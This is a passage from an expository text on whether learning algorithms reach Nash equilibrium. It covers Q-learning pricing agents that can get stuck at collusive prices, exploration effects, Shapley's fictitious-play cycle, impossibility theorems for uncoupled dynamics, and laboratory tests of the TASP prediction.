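Suppose cost is 20, buyers want 50 units, and the sellers can charge any whole number from 25 to 100. Because prices can't go below 25, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both sellers charge 25 and each earns 125 a round. Let α be 0.1 and d be 0.9.

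If both sellers charge 60 in every round, each earns 1,000 a round, for a discounted total of 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = 10,000. Once A's estimate for 60 reaches 10,000, further updates leave it there. Now suppose A's estimate for 59 is 9,000. That is too low, because charging 59 once and then going back to 60 would be worth 1,950 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 10,950. Without exploration, A charges 59 only if the estimate for 59 is the highest, and that estimate changes only when A charges 59, so it stays at 9,000.

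The two sellers' estimates, 152 numbers in this example, make up the state of the system. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves. Zhang Xu and Wei Zhao prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that without exploration, every run ends in an absorbing state where both sellers charge the same price. Any price on the list can be that price, as long as its estimate has settled and every other estimate is lower. Unequal prices can't last, because the more expensive seller earns nothing and its estimate for that price falls by 1 percent a round until another price looks better.

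So a run without exploration can stop at 60 or 100 and stay there however long it continues, even though either seller could nearly double its profit by undercutting.

### Why rare experiments favour the equilibrium

If both sellers explore with a small, constant probability, they can leave any state, so no state is absorbing any more. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the sellers spend in it, over an endless run, stays above zero as the exploration rate shrinks towards zero. Xu and Zhao prove that exactly one state is stochastically stable. In that state, both sellers charge the equilibrium price and their estimates for all other prices are correct.

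In the example, each seller's estimate for 25 in that state is 125/(1 − 0.9) = 1,250. Its estimate for every other price is 0.9 × 1,250 = 1,125, because a higher price sells nothing for one round before the seller goes back to 25. If A alone tries 40, it earns nothing and its estimate for 40 stays at 1,125. The sellers can leave this state only if both experiment at once, but one joint experiment at 40 raises each seller's estimate for 40 only to 1,175, still below 1,250.

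One seller's experiments are enough to move the sellers out of any other settled state, and a series of such experiments leads from each of those states to the equilibrium. Leaving the equilibrium requires both sellers to experiment in the same round. With an exploration rate of one in a thousand, a given seller experiments about once every thousand rounds, but both experiment in the same round only about once every million. This difference grows as experiments become rarer, so the sellers spend nearly all their time at the equilibrium.

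The theorem describes what happens as exploration becomes very rare. It doesn't give how much of the time sellers spend at equilibrium when they explore in, say, one round out of ten.

### Why the approach is so slow

Xu and Zhao's account of the delay starts with ordinary undercutting. When A experiments with 59, its estimate for that price moves only a tenth of the way from 9,000 to 10,950, so it stays below the 10,000 estimate for 60. A needs seven experiments with 59 before that estimate exceeds the one for 60. It then charges 59 every round and takes the whole market. B sells nothing, its estimate for 60 falls, and it eventually switches. If it switches to a price below 59, A starts losing sales.

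If nothing interrupted this process, prices would fall to 25 fairly directly. But the estimates for low prices are often far too high to last once a seller charges those prices regularly. Suppose A experiments with 25 while both sellers normally charge 60. A earns 250 that round, and the update adds 0.9 × 10,000 for going back to 60 afterwards, so the estimate for 25 moves towards 9,250. That is a fair value for charging 25 once, but charging 25 in every round is worth at most 2,500, even if A always has the market to itself.

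When undercutting later brings A's price down to 25, A charges 25 every round and its estimate for that price falls towards 2,500. Long before the estimate gets there, some higher price looks better and A jumps up to it. B's low prices have the same problem, so B may jump as well. Xu and Zhao call this a bilateral rebound. The price path then resembles an Edgeworth cycle, in which sellers undercut each other step by step, jump back up and start again.

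The estimates have changed, even though the prices show no progress. A adopted 25 because its estimate for that price was the highest, and dropped that price because the estimate was no longer the highest. A's other estimates didn't move while it was charging 25, so the estimate for 25 must have fallen. Each cycle therefore removes some of the excess from the estimates for low prices. Once the excess is gone, the sellers have no reason to rebound.

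Exploration also restores the excess. Whenever the sellers have settled at a high price and one of them tries a low one, the estimate for the low price rises again. The sellers therefore need exploration to start undercutting each other, but it also undoes the results of the undercutting.

Xu and Zhao tested this explanation by changing how sellers explore. Their simulated sellers had no costs, chose among 100 prices between 0.1 and 1, and explored at a rate ε of one in ten billion. Experiments were so rare that a computer could not simulate every round, so the program skipped the rounds between them by calculating where the sellers' estimates would end up. The table measures time in steps of 1/ε rounds, the average wait between one seller's experiments. The medians and maximums cover many combinations of learning settings.

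| How the two sellers explore | Median time to equilibrium | Longest time recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Both try random prices | 1,700 steps | 6.1 billion steps |
| One tries random prices, the other never explores | 2,100 steps | 140,000 steps |
| One tries random prices, the other only its best response | 57 steps | 5,100 steps |

When both sellers explored at random, 7 percent of the settings did not reach equilibrium within the computing budget, so the true maximum is higher than 6.1 billion. Stopping one seller from exploring hardly changed the median but removed the extreme delays. Since the sellers, the game and the update rule were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that experiments with unprofitable prices cause them.

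### A random walk towards the equilibrium

To estimate how long a run should take, Xu and Zhao replace the sellers with a much simpler process. A walker starts at position 0 and stops on reaching position L, which stands for the equilibrium. At each step it moves forward with probability p, moves back with probability q, and otherwise stays where it is. At position 0 it cannot move back. The expected number of steps is

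H = L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1]

or L(L + 1)/(2p) if p and q are equal.

| Probability of moving forward, back | Expected steps, L = 20 | Expected steps, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2 | 180 | 380 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 840 | 3,280 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | About 99,500 | About 332 million |

In the top row, the walker tends to move forward, so doubling the distance roughly doubles the time. In the bottom row it tends to move back, and doubling the distance multiplies the time by more than 3,000.

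The formula adds up the average time the walker needs to advance from each position to the next. From position 0, this takes 1/p steps. From any later position, it takes 1/p steps plus q/p times the average for the previous position, because the walker sometimes slips back and has to regain the lost ground. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the average is 5 steps at position 0, 12.5 at position 1 and 23.75 at position 2. By position 19 it is about 33,000 steps.

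One step lasts about 1/ε rounds, where ε is the exploration rate. If ε is one in a thousand, 180 steps take about 180,000 rounds and 99,500 steps take nearly 100 million. A modest change in the odds of each step can therefore make one run take more than 500 times as long as another with the same game, equilibrium and exploration rate.

In the model, a very slow run also shows little sign of progress. A walker that tends to move back spends most of its time near the start, until an unusual series of forward steps takes it all the way across. An analyst who extrapolated from the first half of such a run would predict that the walker never arrives.

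### What the discount factor and learning rate do

Xu and Zhao fitted this model to simulated convergence times, and it accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in their logarithm. The two quantities that matter are α(1 − d), the speed at which an estimate moves when a seller charges its favourite price every round, and αd, which sets how strongly an experiment pulls an estimate towards the highest current estimate. When α(1 − d) is smaller, each round of undercutting achieves less and the walk is longer. When both sellers explore at random, a larger αd makes backward steps more likely relative to forward ones.

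The figures in the next table come from the fitted equations, with L proportional to about the −1.56 power of α(1 − d). They are rough, especially where p and q are nearly equal, and the bottom row is outside the range of the fitted data.

| Learning rate α | Discount factor d | Length of walk L | p − q | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 7 | −0.0006 | 570 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 13 | −0.007 | 2,700 |
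| 0.1 | 0.75 | 37 | −0.014 | 580,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 109 | −0.004 | 12 million |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 243 | 0.0001 | 550,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 1,354 | 0.004 | 330,000 |

A higher discount factor always slows the sellers, because it lengthens the walk and makes backward steps more likely. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the same equations give more than 10^17 steps. Simulations often use discount factors at least that high, so it isn't surprising that researchers seldom see sellers without memory reach the equilibrium.

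The learning rate has a less regular effect. With a discount factor of 0.75, halving the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 makes convergence about 20 times slower, but lowering it further to 0.03 removes the backward tendency, and convergence time falls. Xu and Zhao found the same rise and fall, followed by a second rise, in simulations they had not used to fit the model. A run that slows down at one smaller learning rate may therefore speed up at an even smaller one.

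### Runs that really do stop

Many published experiments turn exploration off or never use it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, show how much the results then depend on what the sellers learn from each round. Their two sellers had a cost of 2 and chose among 100 prices up to 10, which was also the monopoly price. The sellers did not value future profits and never tried prices at random. But their starting estimates were higher than any possible profit, so each price a seller tried earned less than estimated, and the seller kept moving on to another.

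In one version, each seller updated only its estimate for the price it had charged. In the other, each seller used its rival's price to work out what every price would have earned, then updated all its estimates.

| What the seller updates | Price at which runs settled | Rounds until all 100 runs had settled |
|---|---|---|
| Every price | 2.13 in every run | About 105 |
| Only the price it charged | Median 8.34, lowest 5.06 | About 4,600 |

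The higher of the game's two equilibrium prices was 2.13. Each seller charged 8.34 and earned 3.17 a round, but either could have earned 6.24 by charging 0.10 less. Their estimates for lower prices had fallen in early rounds, when the rival happened to undercut them, and the sellers never charged those prices again.

Updating every price prevents this. If the sellers stayed at 8.34, each would keep updating its estimate for 8.24 towards 6.24 without ever charging it, until 8.24 had the highest estimate. Asker and colleagues prove that when sellers ignore the future, such play can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. Xu and Zhao add that play can't cycle forever when sellers have no memory, so these sellers reach the equilibrium from any starting point without exploring.

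Temporary exploration helped only partly. In another test, Asker and colleagues let the sellers that updated only one price experiment for 10,000 rounds and then stop. With little experimentation, the median final price was 8.03. When the sellers experimented so much that they were still trying random prices in 40 percent of rounds at the end of that period, the median was 4.15, but some runs still settled at 10. Once exploration stopped, the sellers settled at whatever shared price was best according to their estimates at that point.

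Adding sellers brought prices down, and the share of runs that settled above equilibrium fell from 100 percent with two sellers to 71.5 percent with three and 12.1 percent with five. In the electricity auctions, by contrast, fewer runs reached equilibrium as the number of sellers grew. The comparison is inexact because the electricity-auction agents used neural networks and many of their runs were still changing when they ended. Still, it is a reason not to treat being further from equilibrium after a fixed number of rounds as the same thing as being more likely to get stuck.

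In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman study the same trap in sellers that remember the previous round's prices. Their sellers experiment until a deadline and then always charge the price with the highest estimated value. A high price becomes permanent if, at the deadline, it has the highest estimate in the situations that matter and no other price's estimate exceeds the value of charging the high price forever. Both conditions can hold even when undercutting would be profitable, as long as the sellers have not learned that it is.

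Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability even if all estimates start at zero. Their proof considers only the case where both sellers draw the same high price in every round of experimentation. With two sellers and 15 prices, the resulting lower bound on the probability is at most 1 in 50,625, so the proof shows that lock-in is possible but not that it is common.

The same argument applies to any price at which both sellers make a profit, including the competitive one. Sellers may therefore stop at the equilibrium price without having learned that other prices are worse. A run that ends at the predicted price is weaker evidence for the theory if exploration had stopped by then.

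Exploration that fades away has much the same effect as a deadline. Suppose a seller experiments with probability 1 in the first round, and each later probability is 0.999 times the one before. The seller will make about 1,000 experiments in total, however long the run lasts. After 10,000 rounds, the expected number of further experiments is about 0.05.

### Cycles of cooperation

Some sellers neither settle at a high price nor approach the equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players have 2 dollars each and choose whether to put the money into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is split equally. Each player ends with 2g if both contribute and 2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player ends with g and the other with 2 + g. The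 only equilibrium is for neither to contribute.

In simulations with a large g, the players switched back and forth between contributing and keeping the money, but contributed most of the time. While both are contributing, each player learns from occasional experiments that keeping the money pays well. Eventually one player switches, the other soon follows, and both earn only 2. Their estimates for keeping the money fall quickly because they now choose it in every round. They rarely contribute, so their estimates for contributing hardly change and still reflect the higher payoffs from when both contributed. Both players soon return to contributing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, since the players' errors line up although they experiment independently.

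In a continuous-time approximation, players who start with identical estimates can keep cooperating from some starting points if their exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 this threshold is about 0.67, so even players who choose at random in half of all rounds could remain partly cooperative. Above the threshold, the players always end up keeping their money. Learners that update all their estimates at the same speed never get stuck in cooperation.

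This result is compatible with the theorem that only the equilibrium survives when exploration is rare, because the two take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza hold the exploration rate fixed and make the learning steps extremely small, so each experiment matters only through its average effect, and players who start alike stay alike. Xu and Zhao keep the learning steps at a fixed size and make exploration extremely rare. In an actual run, one player experiments when the other doesn't, and these differences build up until the players fall into mutual defection, which is hard to leave.

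Xu and Zhao's simulations support their account when exploration is rare. Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous-time theory predicts more cooperation as exploration falls, but cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation for values of g up to 1.6. With a small learning rate, play eventually reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting earns only slightly more than cooperating. But Banchio and Mantegazza's theory matched the simulations well at the exploration rate of 0.1 that they used. With similar settings, the cycles should continue for as long as an experiment is likely to run.

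### When waiting would not help

The theorem about rare experiments also depends on how sellers explore. It assumes that the probability of trying any price falls in proportion to the exploration rate, regardless of the seller's estimate for that price. Under Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax or logit exploration, the probability of charging a price is instead proportional to e^(estimate/τ), where τ is the temperature. As in smooth fictitious play, the seller fairly often tries prices it estimates to be slightly worse, and hardly ever tries those it estimates to be much worse.

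Xu and Zhao point out that this makes a high price much harder to leave if the estimates for competitive prices have fallen far below it. They report that Arthur Dolgopolov proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be stochastically stable with this rule. Chica and colleagues say one condition is that the players learn fast enough.

Under those conditions, extending the run would not bring the players to the equilibrium, and lowering the temperature would keep them closer to cooperation. The result covers a game with two actions. Xu and Zhao left Boltzmann exploration out of their own theorem because it is much harder to analyse with many prices, so it may not have the same effect in Bertrand competition. But agents can explore forever without reaching equilibrium, and whether they do depends on the exploration rule as well as the game.

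### Tests to run

An experimenter whose sellers are still at 60 after a long run can use five tests to find out why.

**Lengthening the horizon tenfold** works best with many copies of the run, because the share of copies that arrive is more informative than the trend in any one copy. For the walk that needs 99,500 steps on average, about 10 percent of copies should arrive within 10,000 steps and about 63 percent within 100,000. If the walk needs only 840 steps on average, practically every copy should arrive within 10,000, so copies that haven't moved by then have some other problem. If no copy arrives at either length, the test can't separate an extremely slow run from one that is stuck.

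An experimenter learns little from a longer run if exploration has faded, because the extra rounds contain almost no experiments. The experimenter should fix the exploration rate at a small value and record which price each seller considers best, since the prices charged include random trials. Repeating the run at two or three rates also helps. Xu and Zhao found nearly the same number of steps at rates of one in 100,000 and one in ten billion. If halving the rate roughly doubles the number of rounds, single experiments are probably driving a slow approach. If the sellers leave 60 only at high rates, exploration may be adding noise to the price instead of helping them learn.

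One test is to restart the run from the equilibrium, with both opening prices set to 25. The experimenter also has to load the equilibrium estimates, 1,250 for a price of 25 and 1,125 for every other price, because otherwise the sellers would return to 60 as soon as they used their old estimates. Exploration has to stay on, because without it the sellers would stay at any shared price and the test would prove nothing. If the sellers stay at 25 for far longer than a few steps, they can keep the equilibrium but have trouble finding it. If they soon drift up, as the electricity-auction agents with the smallest memories did, the problem is not a lack of time.

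An experimenter can test whether a run is stuck by forcing A to charge 59 for long enough to correct its estimate, then releasing it. One round is too few, since A needs seven trials in the example to learn that 59 is better. If A keeps charging 59 and B moves too, the sellers had stayed at 60 because neither had learned that undercutting was more profitable. If both later return to high prices, inflated estimates may be the cause. Among sellers with memory, the return could also be part of a strategy that punishes undercutting, and Chica and colleagues warn that looking only for punishment can miss sellers that are locked in.

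A related test is to stop one seller from exploring while the other continues. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, this removed the longest delays. If it also brings a stalled run to equilibrium, the sellers were probably undoing each other's progress. Xu and Zhao also discuss Xavier Lambin's simulations of a new firm entering a market. The established firm had stopped exploring, and prices reached the equilibrium with only the newcomer experimenting.

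**Value estimates, as well as prices, can help show whether a run is slow or stuck.** The experimenter can compare the estimate for each price with what that price is really worth against the rival's current price. A seller locked at 60 might value a price of 59 at 9,000 when it is worth 10,950, and without exploration that error never shrinks. In a slow run, the estimates keep changing even when prices seem to cycle. Xu and Zhao tracked each seller's lowest estimate. When only one seller explored, the other's lowest estimate fell steadily until play reached the equilibrium. When both explored, the lowest estimate repeatedly rose again.

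They counted a run as finished only when the estimate for every price other than the equilibrium price had fallen below the value of staying at equilibrium, which is 1,250 in the example. This rule avoids mistaking a brief visit to 25 during a price cycle for reaching equilibrium. A regulator usually can't apply it, because it sees only prices, but a firm can inspect its own software. The electricity-auction agents have no table of estimates, but an experimenter can query an agent's critic network for the value of charging 59 when both sellers are charging 60, and compare it with the 1,950 that the seller would actually earn that round.

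## When learning never settles at an equilibrium

Some learners keep changing their play for as long as the game lasts, and extra rounds bring them no closer to an equilibrium. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the first example in 1964. It has only two players with three actions each, and they learn by fictitious play, which always converges on average in two-player zero-sum games.

### Shapley's cycle

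In a simple version of Shapley's game, A and B each name 1, 2 or 3. A earns a point if the numbers match. B earns a point if B's number follows A's, where 1 follows 3. In the only equilibrium, each player names each number a third of the time and earns a third of a point per round on average.

Suppose both players use fictitious play, start by naming 1, and keep their current number when another is equally good. A names the number B has named most often, and B names the successor of the number A has named most often.

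| Rounds | A names | B names | Length of run | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | B |
| 4–7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | A |
| 8–14 | 2 | 3 | 7 | B |
| 15–26 | 3 | 3 | 12 | A |
| 27–45 | 3 | 1 | 19 | B |
| 46–74 | 1 | 1 | 29 | A |
| 75–118 | 1 | 2 | 44 | B |
| 119–184 | 2 | 2 | 66 | A |

Each run ends when a new number overtakes the old favourite in one player's record. Eventually, each run lasts about 47 percent longer than the one before. Six runs make a full cycle, so each cycle takes nearly ten times as long as the last.

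Runs lengthen in ordinary rock-paper-scissors too, but only by two rounds at a time, so each new run is a smaller share of the rounds played and the averages settle. In Shapley's game, the latest run always makes up nearly a third of all rounds so far, so the share of rounds in which A has named any given number keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent. NashConv for the average strategies is 0.31 after 184 rounds and 0.29 after 956, and it levels off near 0.28 at the same point in later cycles.

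An experimenter can test for this difference by tracking the latest run's share of all rounds. If the share shrinks, the averages may be settling. If it stays constant, they are not, and extending the experiment won't help.

The players earn more in the cycle than they would at equilibrium. One of them scores in every round, so together they earn 1 point a round, compared with two-thirds of a point at equilibrium.

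### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

Shapley's example concerns one learning rule, and a better rule might have reached equilibrium. Researchers later found similar failures for many other rules, all of which moved players towards strategies with higher payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced these failures to what the players know rather than how they reason.

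Hart and Mas-Colell studied continuous-time learning rules that are uncoupled, meaning they don't use the other players' payoffs. They proved that no smooth rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their definition of convergence requires small displacements from the equilibrium to die out at a steady rate.

One of their two proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds earns 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads half the time. The argument then goes as follows:

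- Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 0.52 while the other two stay at 0.5.
- These strategies are the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which player 3 earns 1.083 instead of 1 for showing heads against tails. A convergent rule must leave all three players where they are in that game.
- Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled rule therefore moves player 1 the same way in both, so player 1 also stays at 0.52 in the original game.
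- The same reasoning applies to each of the players, so none of them corrects a small displacement of its own.

A small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium can shrink to a point only if its volume falls. Near the equilibrium, the volume changes at a rate equal to the sum of the players' own corrections, which is zero. So if play moves towards the equilibrium in some directions, it must move away in others.

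Pricing agents that do not know each other's costs are uncoupled in this sense. The theorem still allows uncoupled rules to converge in some families of games, and there are families where they do. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that a player can infer something about the others' payoffs from the fact that a game belongs to such a family. In a zero-sum game, for example, one player's payoffs determine the other's.

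Hart and Mas-Colell also note that reaching an equilibrium is harder than being in one. Players who know everyone's strategies and their own payoffs can check whether they are at an equilibrium, but the theorem shows that this information isn't always enough for them to reach one.

### A game that defeats every smooth rule

Perhaps players who know all the payoffs could do better. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that even this is not always enough. They found a two-player game with three actions each in which no rule meets all of these conditions:

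- The next strategies depend only on the current ones, change continuously with them, and involve no chance.
- Players who start at an equilibrium stay there.
- Play converges in a strict sense. Some continuous quantity, called a Lyapunov function, falls whenever play is away from equilibrium, as altitude falls when water runs downhill, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

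The game's equilibria form a closed loop. If the learning rule led from every starting point to the loop, it would continuously shrink the whole space of strategies onto a thin tube around it. This is impossible because the space has no hole and the tube does, just as nobody can shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

The theorem rules out convergence in the strict, downhill sense, but not in the weaker sense that play ends at an equilibrium from every starting point. For example, suppose the equilibria are the points on the rim of a disc, and a learning rule moves every point inside the disc straight up, more and more slowly near the rim, while leaving the rim itself still. Every point ends on the rim. But a point just inside the bottom of the rim travels across the whole disc to the top, so a tiny disturbance can send play from one equilibrium to a distant one.

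Biggar and colleagues stress how much these conditions matter. If ordinary convergence is enough, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game. In almost all games, those without numerical coincidences in their payoffs, this rule meets even the strict conditions. But players must already know an equilibrium to follow it. Biggar and colleagues prove that if each step of such a rule were easy to compute, finding equilibria would be easy too.

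They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always converges, even one that needs exponentially many steps. They have proved a weaker version for rules that have an easily computed Lyapunov function, but the full conjecture is still open, and they argue that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the rest.

Aiming for an approximate equilibrium does not avoid the impossibility. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, extends the result to ε-equilibria with ε up to about 0.09, for payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. The impossibility then holds for a whole range of games, not just those with coincidences in their payoffs. But this extension assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium, which most learners would not do.

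The theorem is a strong argument against defending equilibrium on the grounds that players always reach it eventually. It is much less informative about a particular learning program, especially one that explores at random.

### Random search and what it costs

Learning rules that use randomness can get around both impossibility theorems. Players who keep switching to random strategies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, but they also need a way to recognise it and stay there.

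In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that remembering two rounds is enough for players to reach an equilibrium in games that have one without randomisation. A player repeats its action if no player's action changed between the last two rounds and its own was a best response to the others. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. Once all players have played the same equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it.

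This can take a very long time. Suppose two sellers with a cost of 20 choose whole-number prices from 25 to 100, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge 25. There are 76 × 76 = 5,776 pairs of prices, and the sellers have to hit the equilibrium pair by chance twice in a row, which takes about 33 million rounds on average. With three sellers, it takes about 190 billion.

Learning rules that use only the previous round cannot guarantee that players reach an equilibrium without randomisation in every game that has one, but the exceptions may be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that with many players, one such rule reaches this kind of equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

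In 2006, the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed regret testing, a method for games in which players may have to randomise. Each player picks a random mix of actions and uses it for a long block of rounds, with occasional experiments. If some action did clearly better in the experiments than the mix did, the player draws a new mix. Otherwise, the player usually keeps the old one. Players need to see only their own payoffs. In 2007, Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi modified the method so that play converges to an equilibrium with probability one in almost all finite games.

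These rules are guaranteed to reach equilibrium eventually, but they search for it blindly, and each extra player or action gives them more to search. Hart and Mansour's communication results imply that every uncoupled rule takes exponentially long in some games with many players, so the guarantee is of little use to someone running an hourly auction.

### Chaos around a single equilibrium

The games discussed so far have at least three players or three actions per player. Wagner (2013), in *The Explanatory Relevance of Nash Equilibrium*, found that learning can fail to settle even with two strategies and a single equilibrium, and argued that this weakens explanations of behaviour that appeal to equilibrium.

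In Wagner's example, members of a large population meet in random pairs. Strategy 1 earns 1 against itself and 2 against strategy 2. Strategy 2 earns 3 against strategy 1 and 1 against itself. In equilibrium, a third of the population uses strategy 1. After each round, all members revise their strategies at the same time by copying others. The chance of copying someone is proportional to e^(b × payoff), so members favour successful strategies more strongly when b is larger.

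| b | What happens to the share using strategy 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | It settles at one third |
| 3.5 | It repeats a cycle of four values |
| 5 | It varies chaotically |
| 15 | It repeats a cycle of three values |

With b = 5 and 10 percent of people starting on strategy 1, the share using it goes to 79 percent, then 0.4, 37, 26 and 51 percent. When few people use strategy 1, its payoff is high, so many people adopt it at once and the payoff falls.

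Biologists explain why many species have about as many males as females by showing that an even ratio is an equilibrium, and economists explain prices in the same way. These explanations assume that some process brings individuals to the equilibrium. Wagner argues that if a natural process fails to do so even in the simplest games, pointing out the equilibrium may explain nothing about what people do.

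Fudenberg and Levine had already answered a similar argument in their 1998 textbook, saying that people caught in a lasting cycle would eventually notice the pattern and exploit it. This reply applies easily to Shapley's game, where A names 1 for 44 rounds in a row while B scores every time. Wagner responds that chaotic play has no repeating pattern to notice, and that small errors in measuring the current state quickly ruin any forecast. Raising b causes the trouble by making people respond better to current payoffs, but it doesn't help anyone foresee that everybody else is about to make the same switch. Wagner's example shows that one kind of sophistication can hurt, but it leaves open whether foresight would help.

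Another reply is that the chaos comes from everyone revising at once. If members revise at different moments, the share moves gradually and settles at one third. Wagner accepts that simultaneous revision is unrealistic in some settings but defends it in others, such as pupils choosing each morning what to wear to school. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) found that three learning and imitation models that are identical in continuous time can behave very differently in discrete rounds. So a proof that learning converges in continuous time is weak evidence that a program learning in rounds will converge.

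In Wagner's example, the equilibrium still predicts the average share using strategy 1, though not the share in any particular round. If x is that share in a given round, each round adds b × (1 − 3x) to the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). The odds stay within fixed limits, so these additions must average out to zero over time. The long-run average of x is therefore exactly one third, even when x is chaotic. The six values listed above already average 34 percent.

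### Predicting the average of a cycle

In Shapley's game, even the averages don't converge to the equilibrium, because the runs keep getting longer. But if players give old rounds less and less weight, the cycle settles to a fixed length, and its average settles too. Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins call this average the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon". It predicts the average play of players who never reach equilibrium.

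In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) compared this prediction with the equilibrium prediction in a laboratory experiment. They added a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors. Dumb earns 90 against the other three actions and 0 against itself, and the others earn 20 against Dumb. In the stable version, a win pays 150, a draw 60 and a loss 0. In the unstable version, a win pays 120, a draw 90 and a loss 0.

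In both versions, the only equilibrium has players choosing Dumb half the time and rock, paper and scissors a sixth of the time each. Learning theory predicts that play approaches this equilibrium in the stable version. In the unstable version, players who give less weight to older rounds should cycle through rock, paper and scissors and never choose Dumb.

If play in a short experiment is still changing, the experimenter can't easily tell whether it is diverging or has yet to converge. These games avoid that problem because the two predictions for average play are far apart, so the experimenter can test them without waiting for play to settle.

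In the experiment, 144 participants played 80 rounds against random opponents. Some sessions paid two and a half times as much per point as others, because theory predicts that higher stakes make people respond more sharply to payoffs.

| Game and stakes | Equilibrium share of Dumb | TASP share of Dumb | Observed share of Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high | 50% | 0% | 26% |
| Unstable, low | 50% | 0% | 37% |
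| Stable, high | 50% | – | 38% |
| Stable, low | 50% | – | 42% |

Participants chose Dumb least often in the group where the theory predicted the strongest cycling. That group's reported beliefs about opponents also kept changing. The average change from round to round was only 2 percent smaller in the second half than in the first, compared with 20 to 27 percent in the other groups.

But the share of Dumb was far above zero, and it tended to rise over time even in the unstable game. When Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, the participants' estimated sensitivity to payoffs was too low for the theory to predict cycling. The experiment is fair evidence that an unstable equilibrium attracts less play than a stable one, but poor evidence for the exact average that the TASP predicts.

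*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes that theorists predict, more generally, the set of states that play keeps returning to, whether or not that set is an equilibrium.

### What non-convergence refutes

Suppose two programs using fictitious play are still cycling in Shapley's game after a million rounds. Whether this counts against game theory depends on the claim being tested.

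| Claim | Does the cycle refute it? |
|---|---|
| The game has an equilibrium | No. Naming each number a third of the time is still one |
| At that equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone | No |
| If play settles, it settles at an equilibrium | No. Play has not settled |
| Players who use fictitious play eventually reach equilibrium in this game | Yes |
| Players who learn eventually reach equilibrium in every game | Yes |

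Neither Nash's existence proof nor the definition of equilibrium involves a learning rule, so the cycle doesn't contradict either. But it does refute Graf and colleagues' remark that players should eventually reach equilibrium and stay there, if they meant it to apply to games and learners in general.

A finite simulation cannot prove that play will never converge. The evidence here is a calculation showing that stretches of unchanged play grow in proportion to the time already elapsed. The price cycles of Q-learning sellers can look similar, but each cycle can correct some of the errors that cause it.

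### Games in which arrival is safe

For some kinds of games, researchers have proved that common learning rules do arrive.

| Kind of game | Rules with a guarantee | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Potential games | Best-response dynamics, fictitious play | Play or its average |
| Two-player zero-sum games | Fictitious play, any no-regret rule | Average play only |
| Games solvable by removing dominated strategies | Fictitious play, mean-based algorithms | Play or its average |
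| Supermodular games with one equilibrium | Best-response dynamics, fictitious play | Play or its average |

A strategy is dominated if another strategy does better whatever the other players do. In a supermodular game, raising one's action becomes more attractive when other players raise theirs. Some convergence guarantees also limit how long play can take to approach equilibrium, as the bounds for fictitious play and no-regret rules in zero-sum games do. Others allow very long delays, and fictitious play can take exponentially long in potential games.

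Equilibria that require randomising are much harder to learn. According to Milionis and colleagues' 2022 survey of earlier work, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues helped to show that a large family of no-regret rules is not drawn to such equilibria in effectively any game, even though their regret shrinks as guaranteed. Basic Bertrand competition avoids this problem because each seller can charge one fixed price in equilibrium.

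Whether a Bertrand market belongs to one of the safe classes depends on how buyers respond to prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* shows that if each seller's demand changes linearly with both prices, the market is both a potential game and a supermodular game. If buyers take the cheapest offer, as in the running example, it is generally neither. When B charges 25, A loses nothing by moving from 30 to 40, because it sells nothing at either price. When B charges 35, the same move costs A its whole profit of 500. A's incentive to raise its price can therefore fall when B raises its own, which cannot happen in a supermodular game.

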